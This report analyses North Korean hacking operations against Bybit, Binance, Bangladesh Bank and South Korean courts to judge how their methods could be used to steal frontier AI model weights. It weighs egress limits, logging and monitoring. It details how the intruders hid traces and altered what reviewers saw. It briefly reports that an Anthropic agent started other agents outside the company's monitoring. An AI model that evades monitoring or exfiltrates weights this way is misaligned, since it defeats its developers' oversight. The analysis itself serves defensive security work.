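Such an intrusion is difficult to detect because most of the steps look legitimate. A developer logs in to AWS, an engineer deploys a container, or a coding agent downloads something at the start of a session. Defenders have to notice that the step makes no sense for that person at that moment. On 29 October, the hackers were on Engineer C's computer during the afternoon and evening, but the first alert that Binance's report mentions from that day was about the transfers themselves.

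### The same steps at an AI developer

Engineers at a frontier developer routinely use cloud credentials to start training runs, update the software on inference servers and diagnose failed machines. A thief who takes over an engineer's laptop can do anything the engineer can, unless a security control prevents it. The question is which of the controls developers describe would have stopped the hackers at Safe and Binance.

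Anthropic's controls would probably have stopped the Bybit operation as the hackers carried it out. Its location checks should have blocked the copied token, and users of its privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, whereas Safe's tokens lasted 12 hours. The shorter limit would help less if the hackers kept their access to the laptop, because they could copy a new token after each login.

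The Binance operation would have been harder to stop. The hackers worked from Engineer C's computer, a company machine used by a member of the wallet team, with a credential from Engineer A's computer. A location check would have found nothing wrong. Binance does not say why the hackers combined the two, but doing so gave them a trusted machine and a powerful permission, which they may not have had together on either computer alone.

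By then the hackers also controlled the computers of two colleagues on the same team. In the same position at Anthropic, they might be able to request access to the weights from one computer and approve the request as a second employee from another. This would be harder if the approver had to touch a physical key each time, since malware cannot do that, although a busy person might touch it without reading the request. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its staff need their login keys to approve each request.

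Engineer A's deployment credential should concern an AI developer most. At Binance, it let the hackers run their own program where it could use the signing service. Frontier developers also have engineers and automated systems that deploy new programs to inference servers. A thief who could deploy a program there might get around the second employee's approval, just as a poisoned package could.

A developer can close much of this gap. It can configure its servers to reject any program that did not come from its own build system, and have the build system reject code that a second engineer has not reviewed. A thief with a stolen deployment credential could then restart the company's software but not add code to it. The thief would have to tamper with the build system instead, as the hackers did at 3CX. Confidential computing would add another barrier if the hardware checks which program is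 requesting the weights before decrypting them.

AI agents make the problem larger. An agent that fixes code or manages servers needs credentials, either an engineer's or its own. Frontier developers build these agents and presumably use them more than most companies do. Hackers who can change an agent's settings or instructions can use its access rights without stealing a password, and a few extra commands may not stand out among the thousands that agents run in a day.

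One of Anthropic's agents started others outside the company's monitoring. No attacker was involved, but an intruder with access to a similar agent could have done the same. Anthropic's limits on what employees' devices may run should still stop a backdoor like SOMBERMEME, though, even if an approved agent downloads it.

The hackers found two engineers with direct access to Binance's wallets despite the company's defenses. Binance had stopped dozens of North Korean attempts in the same year and kept its departments separate under a system that dates from a breach in 2019. According to Reuters' source, it also gave only a limited number of engineers direct access to wallets.

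However, Binance's defences may have been weaker in October than they were on paper. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that co-chief executive He Yi said in November that Binance had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. The article does not specify which permissions, or whether the hackers benefited from them. If the AI tool that connected B's computer to A's was part of that push, Binance had itself opened that route a few months earlier. AI developers are under at least as much pressure to give their staff and agents quick, broad access.

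Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work. AI companies have the same difficulty, and their researchers constantly run new and experimental code.

### Does any approved system send weights out?

Both thefts ended at a system built to send money to other people. Binance's signing service routinely produces valid transfers, and Bybit's signers were there to approve them. Once the hackers could give such a system instructions, they had no defences left to break. A frontier developer has no reason to run a service that sends its weights to outsiders. On this view, the hackers' favourite method would get them through an AI company's network but fail at the most important step, getting the weights out.

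The objection is right about the last step, but the robbed systems were less permissive than it implies. Binance's service was supposed to sign withdrawals that had come through the normal process, but the hackers got it to sign transfers that had skipped it. They then got it to sign a delegation that handed control of a wallet to an outside contract. It is hard to think of an everyday reason for an exchange to do that, and Binance is now reviewing which kinds of request its signing rules cover. Like most software, the service could do more than its owners intended.

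Bybit's cold wallet is an even better comparison with stored weights. It makes only occasional transfers, and several people look at each one. The hackers succeeded because those people relied on a website that someone else could change.

AI developers also run systems that move each new model's weights from the training cluster to storage, and from there to the inference servers and any partners' clouds. A thief who controlled one of these systems would try to add a destination. That should be much harder than adding a payee at an exchange, because a developer can fix its short list of destinations in the network equipment and require several people to approve any change. The approvers would need to see the true request, which Bybit's signers did not.

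The thief could also try to steal a copy from one of the approved destinations, if its owner had weaker security than the developer. The developer's own system would then deliver the weights to a network the thief had already broken into, much as JumpCloud's software delivered malware to JumpCloud's customers. But the thief would still have to get the weights out of the partner's guarded network.

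More fundamentally, a thief can reach the weights through any system that reads them, even if that system never sends them out. Every inference server reads them whenever it runs the model. The objection therefore has force only once the hackers can read the file, because they would then have to move a very large amount of data through connections that the developer controls and can cut. At Binance, the malicious contract kept working after the company had suspended withdrawals, but hackers could not keep copying weights from a server that the developer had disconnected.

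North Korea's hackers are skilled at taking over an engineer's rights and using them to reach colleagues and live systems, and this skill carries over to stealing weights. They have done it repeatedly in AWS, in Google Cloud and inside a large company that was expecting them, and engineers at AI developers work with the same kinds of laptop, token and agent. Their skill at getting an approved system to act for them carries over only in part. They have used websites, coding agents and a signing service against their owners, but no published operation shows them getting a system to open a closely guarded file that only a few programs may read. Both thefts ended with a valid signature that a public ledger had to accept, and that final step does not carry over to weights.

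## Learning an unfamiliar system and silencing its checks

A thief who has reached an AI developer's servers may still not know where the weights are, which programs normally read them or what would set off an alarm. Finding out could take weeks of staying hidden. The best evidence of how North Korean hackers handle this comes from their attack on Bangladesh's central bank, which predates their big cryptocurrency thefts. In February 2016, after about a year inside the bank's network, they used its own payment system to request nearly $1 billion from its account in New York.

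*Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018) gives the most detailed account. It contains an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at a North Korean front company. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), unsealed in February 2021, added two defendants and described all three as members of units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau. None has stood trial, so these are still accusations. But the FBI had extensive material, including from searches of about 1,000 email and social media accounts.

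### A job application, then a long wait

The hackers began looking at the websites of Bangladeshi banks in October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they sent ten emails to 16 addresses at Bangladesh Bank. They posed as a job applicant who wanted an interview and included a link to a résumé. (In later operations, they more often posed as the recruiter.) They sent two more emails to ten addresses in February. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the linked file, which probably contained malware.

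By March 2015 the hackers had a backdoor in the bank's network. The backdoor disguised its messages as ordinary encrypted web traffic, which many detection systems ignore because they cannot read it. In May somebody opened bank accounts in the Philippines under invented names, and nine months later those accounts received the stolen money.

Shields describes almost no activity inside the bank between March 2015 and January 2016. The hackers were busy elsewhere in those months, and by December they had broken into banks in Vietnam and the Philippines. They may also have lacked a route to the computers that sent payments abroad. Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, report that Bangladesh Bank connected a new domestic payment system in November 2015 and that the hackers may have exploited weaknesses this exposed. The hackers' year inside the bank is therefore good evidence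 that they can wait, but it is weaker evidence that they used the time to study the bank's systems.

Bangladesh Bank's network was also easy to hide in. The bank had four computers and four servers connected to SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. According to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*, nobody monitored these machines, and they were connected to the open internet. A police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and had linked the machines with second-hand switches that cost $10. The hackers' year undetected there is weak evidence of how long they could stay hidden at an AI developer that monitors its machines.

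On 20 January 2016 the hackers scheduled the installation of another backdoor, which ran only in a computer's memory and so left little for investigators to find on its disk. They briefly logged in to the SWIFT system several times between 24 January and 2 February, apparently as a test. On 29 January they moved to SWIFTLIVE, the bank's main server for SWIFT messages, after trying to log in at least four times. In one attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange, another of their targets. Shields thinks they were running several intrusions at once and mixed them up.

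The hackers may have had help from an insider. SWIFT managers suggested this in emails that February, and a Bangladeshi government panel said in May that it suspected the same, without giving details. SWIFT had a motive for suggesting it, because the bank was blaming SWIFT. Bangladesh's criminal investigation has not settled the matter. Its report was still overdue in November 2026 after a hundred postponements, according to the Bangladeshi news agency bdnews24 (2026). If an insider explained the payment system to the hackers, the theft is weaker evidence that they could learn an unfamiliar system on their own. But the route that Shields describes did not require an insider, and the hackers later did similar things at other banks.

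### Malware written for one bank

Bangladesh Bank handled its SWIFT messages with a program called Alliance Access, which saved a copy of each message in a database and printed a confirmation. Anyone who looked at either record would have seen the false orders.

In April 2016 the defence company BAE Systems found malware that someone in Bangladesh had uploaded to a public collection. BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) concludes that the malware's makers knew Alliance Access well and built it for this one theft. The malware contained the bank's SWIFT code and instructions for a particular model of printer. The title refers to two bytes that the malware changed in the running program, which made the program treat a failed check as a success and let the hackers edit the database.

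| What could have revealed the theft | What the malware was meant to do |
|---|---|
| Saved copies of the false orders | Delete them |
| A sudden fall in the bank's reported balance | Change the figures in the balance messages |
| Printed confirmations | Print altered copies instead |
| The malware itself | Delete itself at 6 am on 6 February |

The malware also watched for staff logging in to the payment system and reported to the hackers every hour.

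Das and Spicer report that malware disabled the printer, whereas BAE Systems found malware that printed altered confirmations, which would have attracted less attention than a broken printer. The hackers may have meant to print altered confirmations but accidentally disabled the printer. The main program's timestamp is from late morning on 5 February, after the orders had gone out, so they were apparently still finishing their tools during the theft, but this is only a guess because hackers can fake timestamps.

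The hackers also failed to erase all their traces. Bank staff shut the server down on 5 February, and when it restarted the next day, the malware did not send the instruction to delete itself, so investigators had a copy to study. A week before the theft, a program on another computer had crashed, probably while a hacker was removing evidence from that computer. The crash saved a copy of the computer's memory, which contained two web addresses that the FBI could connect with the hackers' other operations. The hackers hid the theft long enough for much of the money to disappear, but investigators could still identify them.

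### Days off in three countries

The hackers sent their first transfer order on a Thursday evening in Dhaka. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, so the bank would be nearly empty while offices in New York were open, and those offices would be closed by the time the bank's staff understood what had happened. The Business Standard's *How N Korea trained hackers to almost steal $1bn from Bangladesh* reports that Rakesh Asthana, a security expert, told the BBC that the hackers chose the day for this reason. Monday was also the Lunar New Year holiday in Manila, where the hackers had sent most of the money.

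| Day | Dhaka | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | Most staff have gone home when the first order leaves at about 9 pm | The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) pays five orders and sends a query about 12 others |
| Friday 5 February | A manager finds no printouts, assumes the printer has broken and leaves | Staff review the orders by hand and send two more queries |
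| Saturday 6 February | Staff print the messages at about 12:30 pm and discover the theft | Nobody answers Dhaka's three emails, its phone calls or its fax |
| Monday 8 February | The bank gets SWIFT working and asks for the money back | Staff see the request when they arrive; that evening the Fed says it has alerted the other banks |

The hackers had timed the theft well, and poor communication between the two banks made that timing more effective. The New York Fed queried Bangladesh Bank only through the SWIFT system that the hackers had sabotaged. Bangladesh Bank had no emergency contact at the Fed, so its staff searched the Fed's website and found an email address that was checked only during working hours. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for central banks.

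### Why $850 million stayed in New York

The hackers sent 35 orders for a total of $951 million. The Fed at first rejected all 35 because they did not name the intermediary banks that would pass the money on. The hackers added the names and sent the orders again, and five of them, worth $101 million, went through automatically.

Of the $101 million, $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where the receiving bank stopped it. The remaining $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it was still missing in 2018.

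The word "Jupiter" did more to stop the theft than the spelling mistake that often gets the credit. It was part of the address of the bank in the Philippines, but it was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match led the Fed to look harder at the orders. Four of the five payments that had already gone through also contained the word, but the Fed usually checked payments the day after they were made. Fortune's *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016), an early Reuters report, credited the spelling mistake. The later investigation by Das and Spicer found that the mistake was in the order for Sri Lanka, so it saved only $20 million.

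The hackers were probably slightly more to blame for the outcome than a person familiar with the Fed's response suggested in calling it a "total fluke". Fed staff had already queried 12 of the payments on Thursday because the recipients were individuals. Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 payment orders in the eight months to January 2016, fewer than two per working day, and none was to an individual. The hackers sent 35 in the bank's name in one afternoon, mostly to individuals.

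The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank understood its software much better than its usual practices. They got the format of every order wrong and made no visible effort to imitate the bank's normal payments, although they had access to the system that recorded them. The bank's lawsuit over the theft, in a copy held by the National Security Archive, calls the conspiracy "seamless", but the bank had an obvious interest in making the thieves sound unbeatable.

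### The same work at other banks

The hackers also tailored attacks to other banks, which makes it less likely that they relied on one gifted programmer or an insider. A Vietnamese bank that they attacked in December 2015 kept its SWIFT records as PDF files on another company's server, and its staff read them with a program called Foxit Reader. The hackers made malware that opened in place of Foxit Reader, altered any file that would have revealed the theft, and then displayed the altered file in the real program.

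At an African bank in July 2016, the hackers changed the Alliance Access software almost as they had in Dhaka, but they altered the file on the server's disk instead of the copy in memory. They sent out $104.1 million, which the receiving banks later returned. The indictment also lists thefts through SWIFT from banks in Taiwan, Mexico and Malta between 2017 and 2019. After making their transfers at the Mexican bank, the hackers ran malware on more than 400 computers. They adapted the same approach to cash machines, using malware that made a Pakistani bank's system approve false withdrawals worth $6.1 million.

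The bank in the Philippines discovered the hackers before they could send any money. Investigators probably did the same in Poland, where the hackers had used the financial regulator's website to infect banks that visited it.

The hackers practiced on largely the same software at each bank. More than 11,000 institutions use SWIFT, and one of the hackers' accounts had visited an online SWIFT user guide. What they learned in Vietnam would have helped them in Dhaka two months later. SWIFT's *The Evolving Cyber Threat to the Banking Community* describes attackers whose knowledge of banks' local systems had grown over 18 months, without specifying how many were North Korean.

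### Studying a training cluster

The software that runs a frontier developer's training cluster is harder to study from outside than SWIFT's. Each developer writes much of its own, publishes little about it and probably changes it often. A thief could not practise on a weaker company with the same system, and a tool made for the cluster might not work two months later.

But training clusters also use widely known software, such as the Linux operating system, and a developer has to explain the rest to its own engineers. A compromised engineer's account might give an intruder access to the internal guides and much of the code. The hackers already use AI models, and a capable one could help them understand unfamiliar code much faster than in 2016. Secrecy about the cluster's design would slow them down, but it might not protect a developer for long.

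Someone stealing model weights also loses very little by waiting. An intruder who spends a year inside a developer's network without reaching the current model may still reach its successor, which will probably be better.

The bigger difficulty would be making mistakes without anyone noticing. In Dhaka, the hackers could fail to log in to the most important server and try again because nobody was watching it. The Fed rejected 35 badly written orders in one morning, but the hackers were able to try again the same day. A developer that investigates failed attempts to open its weights might discover an intruder who was still learning the system. Its monitoring may have gaps, as Anthropic's did, but an intruder would have to find one before making a conspicuous mistake.

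### Checks outside the captured network

The malware in Dhaka tampered with records on machines the hackers controlled. It could not alter the New York Fed's copies of the orders, and the Fed's staff stopped most of the money by reviewing those copies.

The later cryptocurrency thefts were similar. The hackers removed their malicious code from Safe's website on the day they robbed Bybit, but the Wayback Machine had already saved a copy. They could not have hidden the transfers in the October 2026 theft from Binance, because the ledger was public. Hackers who rob exchanges therefore depend more on speed than on concealment, so these thefts add little evidence that North Korea's hackers can still keep a theft secret for days while it is going on.

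North Korea's hackers are still good at showing people false information. Bangladesh Bank's staff relied on a printer, the Vietnamese bank's on a PDF reader and Bybit's signers on a website, and in each case the hackers tampered with what those people would see. Engineers at an AI developer rely on screens that summarise what their machines are doing. A thief who controlled the server behind such a screen could disguise a program that was reading the weights as a routine job.

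A developer can guard against this by immediately copying every log to a separate system that the cluster's administrators cannot change, and by measuring traffic in the network equipment instead of on the servers. A thief on a server could still stop it from reporting, but the missing reports would be a reason to investigate. The missing printouts in Dhaka were a similar warning, but the manager thought the printer had broken, as it had before.

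Hiding a payment order is also easier than hiding the removal of a model. An order is one short message, and deleting the local copy removes most of the evidence inside the bank. Model weights would leave in a long transfer, and every network device along the way could measure how much data passed. Disguising the transfer as ordinary encrypted traffic, as the hackers did with their backdoor, would hide its contents but not its size.

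A thief of model weights has one advantage over a bank robber, because nobody can recall a copied file and the thief needs to stay hidden only until the copy is complete. Banks can sometimes recall a payment days later, as the African bank did, so a bank robber has to delay discovery until someone has moved the money on.

North Korea's hackers have repeatedly adapted to systems that few outsiders understood, and the same patience and ability to learn specialised software would help them steal model weights. Their experience of staying hidden and tampering with records would help only partly, since the bank in Dhaka barely monitored its machines and the hackers could not alter the records kept in New York. It is untested whether they could imitate a developer's normal activity well enough to escape constant monitoring. Striking on weekends and holidays would not help against a developer whose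 monitoring runs all the time and can cut a connection without waiting for someone to come to work.

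## Copying out a very large file

The hackers who robbed Bybit and Binance had to send almost no data out of a guarded network. Someone stealing model weights has to send the entire file to a computer outside the developer's control, which takes time and creates traffic that the developer can measure.

### How long the copy would take

The size of the file in bytes is roughly the number of weights, also called parameters, times the number of bytes used to store each one. A trillion parameters at 8 bits (1 byte) each therefore take up a trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB).

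Published models fit this estimate. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its Kimi models. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, most of them stored at 8 bits, and takes up about 1.03 TB. Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, also has about a trillion parameters, but most are stored at 4 bits, so it takes up about 0.59 TB. That is slightly more than half a terabyte because Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision.

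Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, but Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in February 2026. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models already took up terabytes and would grow substantially, which would make a theft easier to notice or prevent. Storing each parameter in fewer bits shrinks the weights, as Moonshot's files show, and so would make a theft harder to notice or prevent.

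A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries a billion bits a second (1 Gbit/s) needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send one. The table gives the times for three file sizes, assuming the connection runs at full speed without a break.

| Speed | 0.5 TB | 1 TB | 3 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
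| 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 28 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 46 days | 93 days | 278 days |

Copying out a 32-byte signing key would take about a quarter of a millisecond even at 1 Mbit/s, so no cryptocurrency exchange could protect its keys by slowing down its network. An AI developer can protect its weights by slowing down its network, but it has to do so deliberately, because machines in a data centre often have connections of 100 Gbit/s or more. At that speed, a terabyte takes 80 seconds to copy out, which is too little time for anyone to respond to an alarm.

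Unlike most stolen data, weights are also worth little if only part of the file is copied. Someone who copies a tenth of a court's records can read that tenth, and the hackers who stole from Binance kept the money from each transfer even if the next one failed. A model passes each input through a long series of layers, so a thief who has only half of them does not have a working model. Further training might repair small gaps, but a developer that cuts the connection when the copy is 60% complete has probably prevented most of the harm.

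### What North Korea has taken from other networks

Four thefts give some idea of how much data North Korean hackers can move.

| Victim | Volume | Period | How the theft came to light | How well the victim was watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, a film studio | About 100 TB, according to the hackers | 2014 | The hackers wiped computers and published files | Apparently missed the data leaving |
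| South Korean military | 235 GB | 2016 | The military found malware | Had overlooked a link between its closed network and the internet |
| South Korean courts | 1,014 GB | January 2021 to February 2023 | Antivirus software found malware | No alert for two years |
| Dozens of South Korean companies | 1.2 TB in total | Known logins from December 2022 to March 2023 | Police told the companies | Most did not know |

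The figure for Sony is the least reliable because the hackers published only a small fraction of what they said they had, and nobody has confirmed the rest. If their claim is true, they copied 100 TB from a large American company, a hundred times the size of a 1 TB model. But they were trying to frighten Sony and had reason to exaggerate, so the figure is weak evidence of what they could do. In its complaint about the Bangladesh Bank theft, the FBI also accuses Park Jin Hyok of taking part in the Sony attack.

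The figure for the military comes from Rhee Cheol-hee, a South Korean lawmaker, who disclosed it in 2017. The stolen files included wartime plans, but investigators could not determine what was in about 80% of the data. The military had meant to keep its internal network separate from the internet, but a connection left over from maintenance work joined the two. The stolen data was only a quarter the size of a 1 TB model, but any developer that plans to keep weights on an isolated network faces the same risk, because one forgotten connection can expose the network to the internet.

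The theft from the courts is better evidence, because about a terabyte came from one organisation's network. The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers stole 1,014GB of data from South Korea* reports that the hackers sent the data out through eight servers, four of them in South Korea. South Korea's intelligence service thinks Lazarus was probably responsible. The files contained names, registration numbers and financial records, and according to NDTV, some were about marriages and personal debts.

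The Korea Daily's *A year later, top court finally admits North Korea may have hacked* reports that the Supreme Court found malware, deleted it and then said it had found no leak of documents. The court later acknowledged that the hackers had been in its network since before 7 January 2021, when the known period of theft begins, so the true total may be higher than 1,014 GB. Investigators could identify only 0.5% of the stolen data, or about 5 GB, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Computer Network Breached by North Korean Hackers*. Daum's editorial *NK cyberattack threat* called it especially chilling that the theft had gone on for so long without setting off any warning.

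The hackers took 763 days to move this data, an average of about 1.3 GB a day, or 0.12 Mbit/s. That is about an eighth of the slowest speed in the table of copying times. They may have sent the data in much faster bursts, since the published accounts give only the total. The theft shows that North Korean hackers can keep a data theft going for two years, but not that they can move a terabyte quickly.

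Andariel stole more data, 1.2 TB, but its thefts are weaker evidence because the data came from many networks. Lee (2023), in *N. Korean hacker group Andariel steals S. Korean defense secrets*, reports that the hackers connected to South Korean companies 83 times from one district of Pyongyang, through rented South Korean servers. The dozens of victims included defence companies, research institutes and drug makers. If "dozens" means at least 24, Andariel took an average of 50 GB or less from each, although it may have taken far more from some. Free Malaysia Today's *S. Korean police launch probe into data obtained by North's hackers* (2023) gives the total as about 250 files. That averages nearly 5 GB per file, so many were probably archives into which the hackers had packed smaller documents.

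The Asia Business Daily's *North Korean hacking group 'Andariel' hacks domestic defense companies* calls the victims "virtually defenseless" and says that most learned of the theft from the police. Others had discovered a break-in and reported it themselves, according to The Record's *A fighter jet and a missile*, and some kept quiet to protect their reputations.

Other North Korean units besides Andariel also steal technical data. The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers have stolen technical data* reports that South Korean police, in a separate investigation, found that Lazarus, Andariel and Kimsuky were behind most of a series of break-ins at ten defence companies over 18 months. North Korea could therefore use people with experience of stealing technical data to try to steal model weights, rather than people who had stolen only money.

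In two of these cases, the hackers used South Korean servers. North Korea has very few internet connections to the rest of the world, but its hackers can first collect stolen data on a rented server almost anywhere. A company that blocked traffic to suspicious countries would still have let data through to a server in its own country, so blocking every unapproved destination is safer.

### How a limit on outgoing traffic works

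Network equipment can record how many bytes each machine sends, where they go and when, even if the traffic is encrypted. If a server that normally sends a few gigabytes a day sends a few hundred, the developer can investigate without knowing what the data is.

Counting bytes also takes much less computation than reading them, so a network device can count all the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic uses AI models to review what its own AI systems do, but the more thorough of its two monitors reads only 0.2% of one large category of internal traffic, according to ai.rud.is.

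An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network in a given time. Equipment at the network's edge enforces the cap, so it still applies to a thief who has taken over a server inside. If the developer lowers the cap from 1 Gbit/s to 10 Mbit/s, copying out a 1 TB model takes more than nine days instead of 2.2 hours.

The extra time is useful only if somebody notices the copying and stops it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets targets for responding to alarming behaviour by the company's own models. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. These targets were not designed for human thieves, but an hour is a reasonable guess at how long a well-prepared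 company would need to stop one. In that time, a thief could copy 450 GB of a 1 TB model at 1 Gbit/s, but only 4.5 GB at 10 Mbit/s.

Binance cancelled the hackers' control of its Ethereum wallet about four hours after the first theft. In four hours, a thief could copy 1.8 TB at 1 Gbit/s. A developer should be able to disconnect a server much faster than Binance could revoke a permission on a blockchain, but only if its night staff have the authority to take a busy system offline.

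A cap also gives the monitoring more chances to work. Suppose it has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the copy on any given day. A thief who needs *T* days then finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. For a 1 TB model:

| Cap | Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed if *p* is 1% | Chance if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 99% | 91% |
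| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 91% | 38% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 39% | Less than 0.01% |

At 1 Gbit/s, a thief will probably finish copying the file before either of these two monitoring systems detects the theft, so it hardly matters which one the developer has. At 1 Mbit/s, the better system stops nearly all thieves, and even the poor one stops most.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes an independent chance of catching the thief each day. If nobody monitors the route the thief uses, a longer theft is no more likely to be caught. Probably nobody was monitoring the traffic at the South Korean courts, since with even a 1% chance of discovery each day, the hackers would have had only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting 763 days. A cap on an unmonitored route would slow the theft without making detection more likely.

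A new model may replace the one being copied before the thief finishes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and by February 2026 it had released three more versions of Opus. A copy that took 93 days would finish at about the time the next version came out. The older model would still be worth stealing, and the thief might be able to finish copying it because developers often keep older versions running for customers.

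### How low the cap can go

A developer cannot reduce the cap to zero, because customers need their answers, but text takes little bandwidth. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes, so a server limited to 1 Mbit/s could still send around 40 per second. Images and large code files would need more bandwidth. The developer also has to limit the combined traffic of its servers, because a thousand of them at 1 Mbit/s each can send as much as one at 1 Gbit/s.

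The servers that answer customers are harder to protect than the cluster that trains the model. A training cluster has no customers, so almost any large flow of data to an outside address is suspicious. A busy service may legitimately send out several terabytes of answers over a few weeks, and weights stolen slowly would add little to that traffic.

The cap would also slow the developer's own deliveries. At 1 Mbit/s, a new 1 TB model would take three months to reach a data centre in another city, so the developer has to exempt some routes. A thief who took over one of these routes would avoid the cap.

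Researchers have also studied ways around egress limits, so the times in these tables are not guaranteed. Nor do these limits stop someone in the data centre from copying the weights to a portable drive. North Korea's known data thefts were remote, and its IT workers try hard to avoid coming to the office, so this is probably not its most likely route.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have announced

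Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 as one of more than 100 new security controls. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* calls them "preliminary" and explains that security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual network use suggests a theft. The company expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being caught. Anthropic's longer report from the same month describes the limits as experimental, whereas many of the other controls followed established practice elsewhere.

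To limit outbound data, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, and it says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The South Korean courts might have discovered the theft of their data much earlier if someone had checked what was leaving their systems and why.

By February 2026, Anthropic no longer called the limits preliminary and listed them first among its ten notable controls for protecting weights. It still claimed only that they make copying the weights slower and easier to detect. The limits were also on the list in August, though they may be among the six controls whose caveats Anthropic withheld.

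Anthropic has not published the size of its egress limit, so nobody outside the company can say whether a thief would need hours, days or months to copy out the weights. Publishing the figure would help thieves plan. Without it, though, the existence of a limit is only weak evidence of safety, because even a limit as high as 1 Gbit/s would count as one.

It is also unclear how widely the egress limits apply. In May 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them. Partners that run its models must provide equivalent security. Anthropic lists what this includes, such as audit logs, separation between systems and approval for access, but egress limits are not on the list. The list may be incomplete, and large cloud companies have their own ways of monitoring traffic, but a thief needs only one copy and would look for the place with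 the loosest limit.

A newer project could make it harder to hide stolen data among a model's answers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype, finished by October 2026, that checks whether the outputs of the company's live service come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic's stated aim is to make sure that nobody has tampered with the outputs. But if a server could send out only text that the model had provably produced, a thief who controlled the server would also find it harder to send out pieces of the weights disguised as answers.

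OpenAI has published less about protecting weights in this way. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it monitors authorised staff's access to the parameters of unreleased models through an interface and limits the rate of that access. It also runs models in closed-off environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. The framework contains no figures and does not describe a cap like Anthropic's, which is designed around the size of the weights.

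OpenAI tightened security on its research networks in the summer of 2026, mainly to contain its own models. It designed the new barriers so that taking over one program or supporting service does not give an intruder a route to the internet or to other internal networks. In August, many tasks involving its Astra models were still on hold because OpenAI had not moved them to the new environments.

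In October, OpenAI said that it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). To get the weights out of a training cluster with no route to the internet, a thief would first have to reach another system that had one. However, the announcement was about what the models can reach. OpenAI has not said that every machine holding a copy of the weights is cut off from the internet, and the servers that answer customers have to stay connected.

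Both companies' recent troubles are a reason for caution about their monitoring. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models and found three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether the company could now confirm that there had been no others. These incidents involved the behaviour of AI models, which should be harder to spot than a large file leaving the network. But a company that has to search old records for incidents did not catch them all as they happened, and a theft of weights has to be caught in progress.

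### A terabyte from a guarded network

North Korea has probably stolen more data than the published cases show. The courts took two years to find their intruders, and most of Andariel's victims learned of the thefts from the police, so other victims may still not know. But thefts are most likely to stay hidden where nobody measures outgoing traffic, so the undiscovered cases probably also involve poorly monitored networks. Finding them would raise the known volume of stolen data, but it would not show that the hackers could get past a strict cap on outgoing traffic.

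North Korea's hackers could handle the amount of data. They have kept access to a network long enough to copy data out slowly, and they know how to set up servers to receive it. A developer that sets a high limit on outbound data, or overlooks a route out of its network, might lose a model to the methods that worked against South Korea's courts.

North Korean hackers' skill at copying out large amounts of data carries over only in part to stealing model weights, because they have shown it against victims that barely monitored their networks. It is untested whether they could get a terabyte past a low cap on outbound data at a company that knows the size of its weights and looks for transfers on that scale.

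## What follows the theft: laundering money and running a model

After stealing cryptocurrency from an exchange, North Korea still has to convert it into money it can spend, and anyone can follow the coins on the public ledger. Stolen model weights leave no such public trail, but the thief has to find a use for them.

### Turning coins into money

Part of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of the dollar. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them in anyone's wallet, but nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether. According to Chainalysis, the thieves therefore hurried to get out of stablecoins. They moved $500 million of them to a wallet set up for swapping. In nearly 20 minutes, they exchanged $325 million for ether worth $285 million, a loss of about 12%, and they sent the remaining $175 million to other wallets. The freezes began at 21:14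 UTC, 50 minutes after the largest transfer left Binance.

Four weeks after the theft, issuers had frozen about $2.85 billion, according to *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. That left roughly $3.45 billion in circulation. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* mentions a US court order to "freeze or seize" $1.2 billion, which presumably covers some of the same money.

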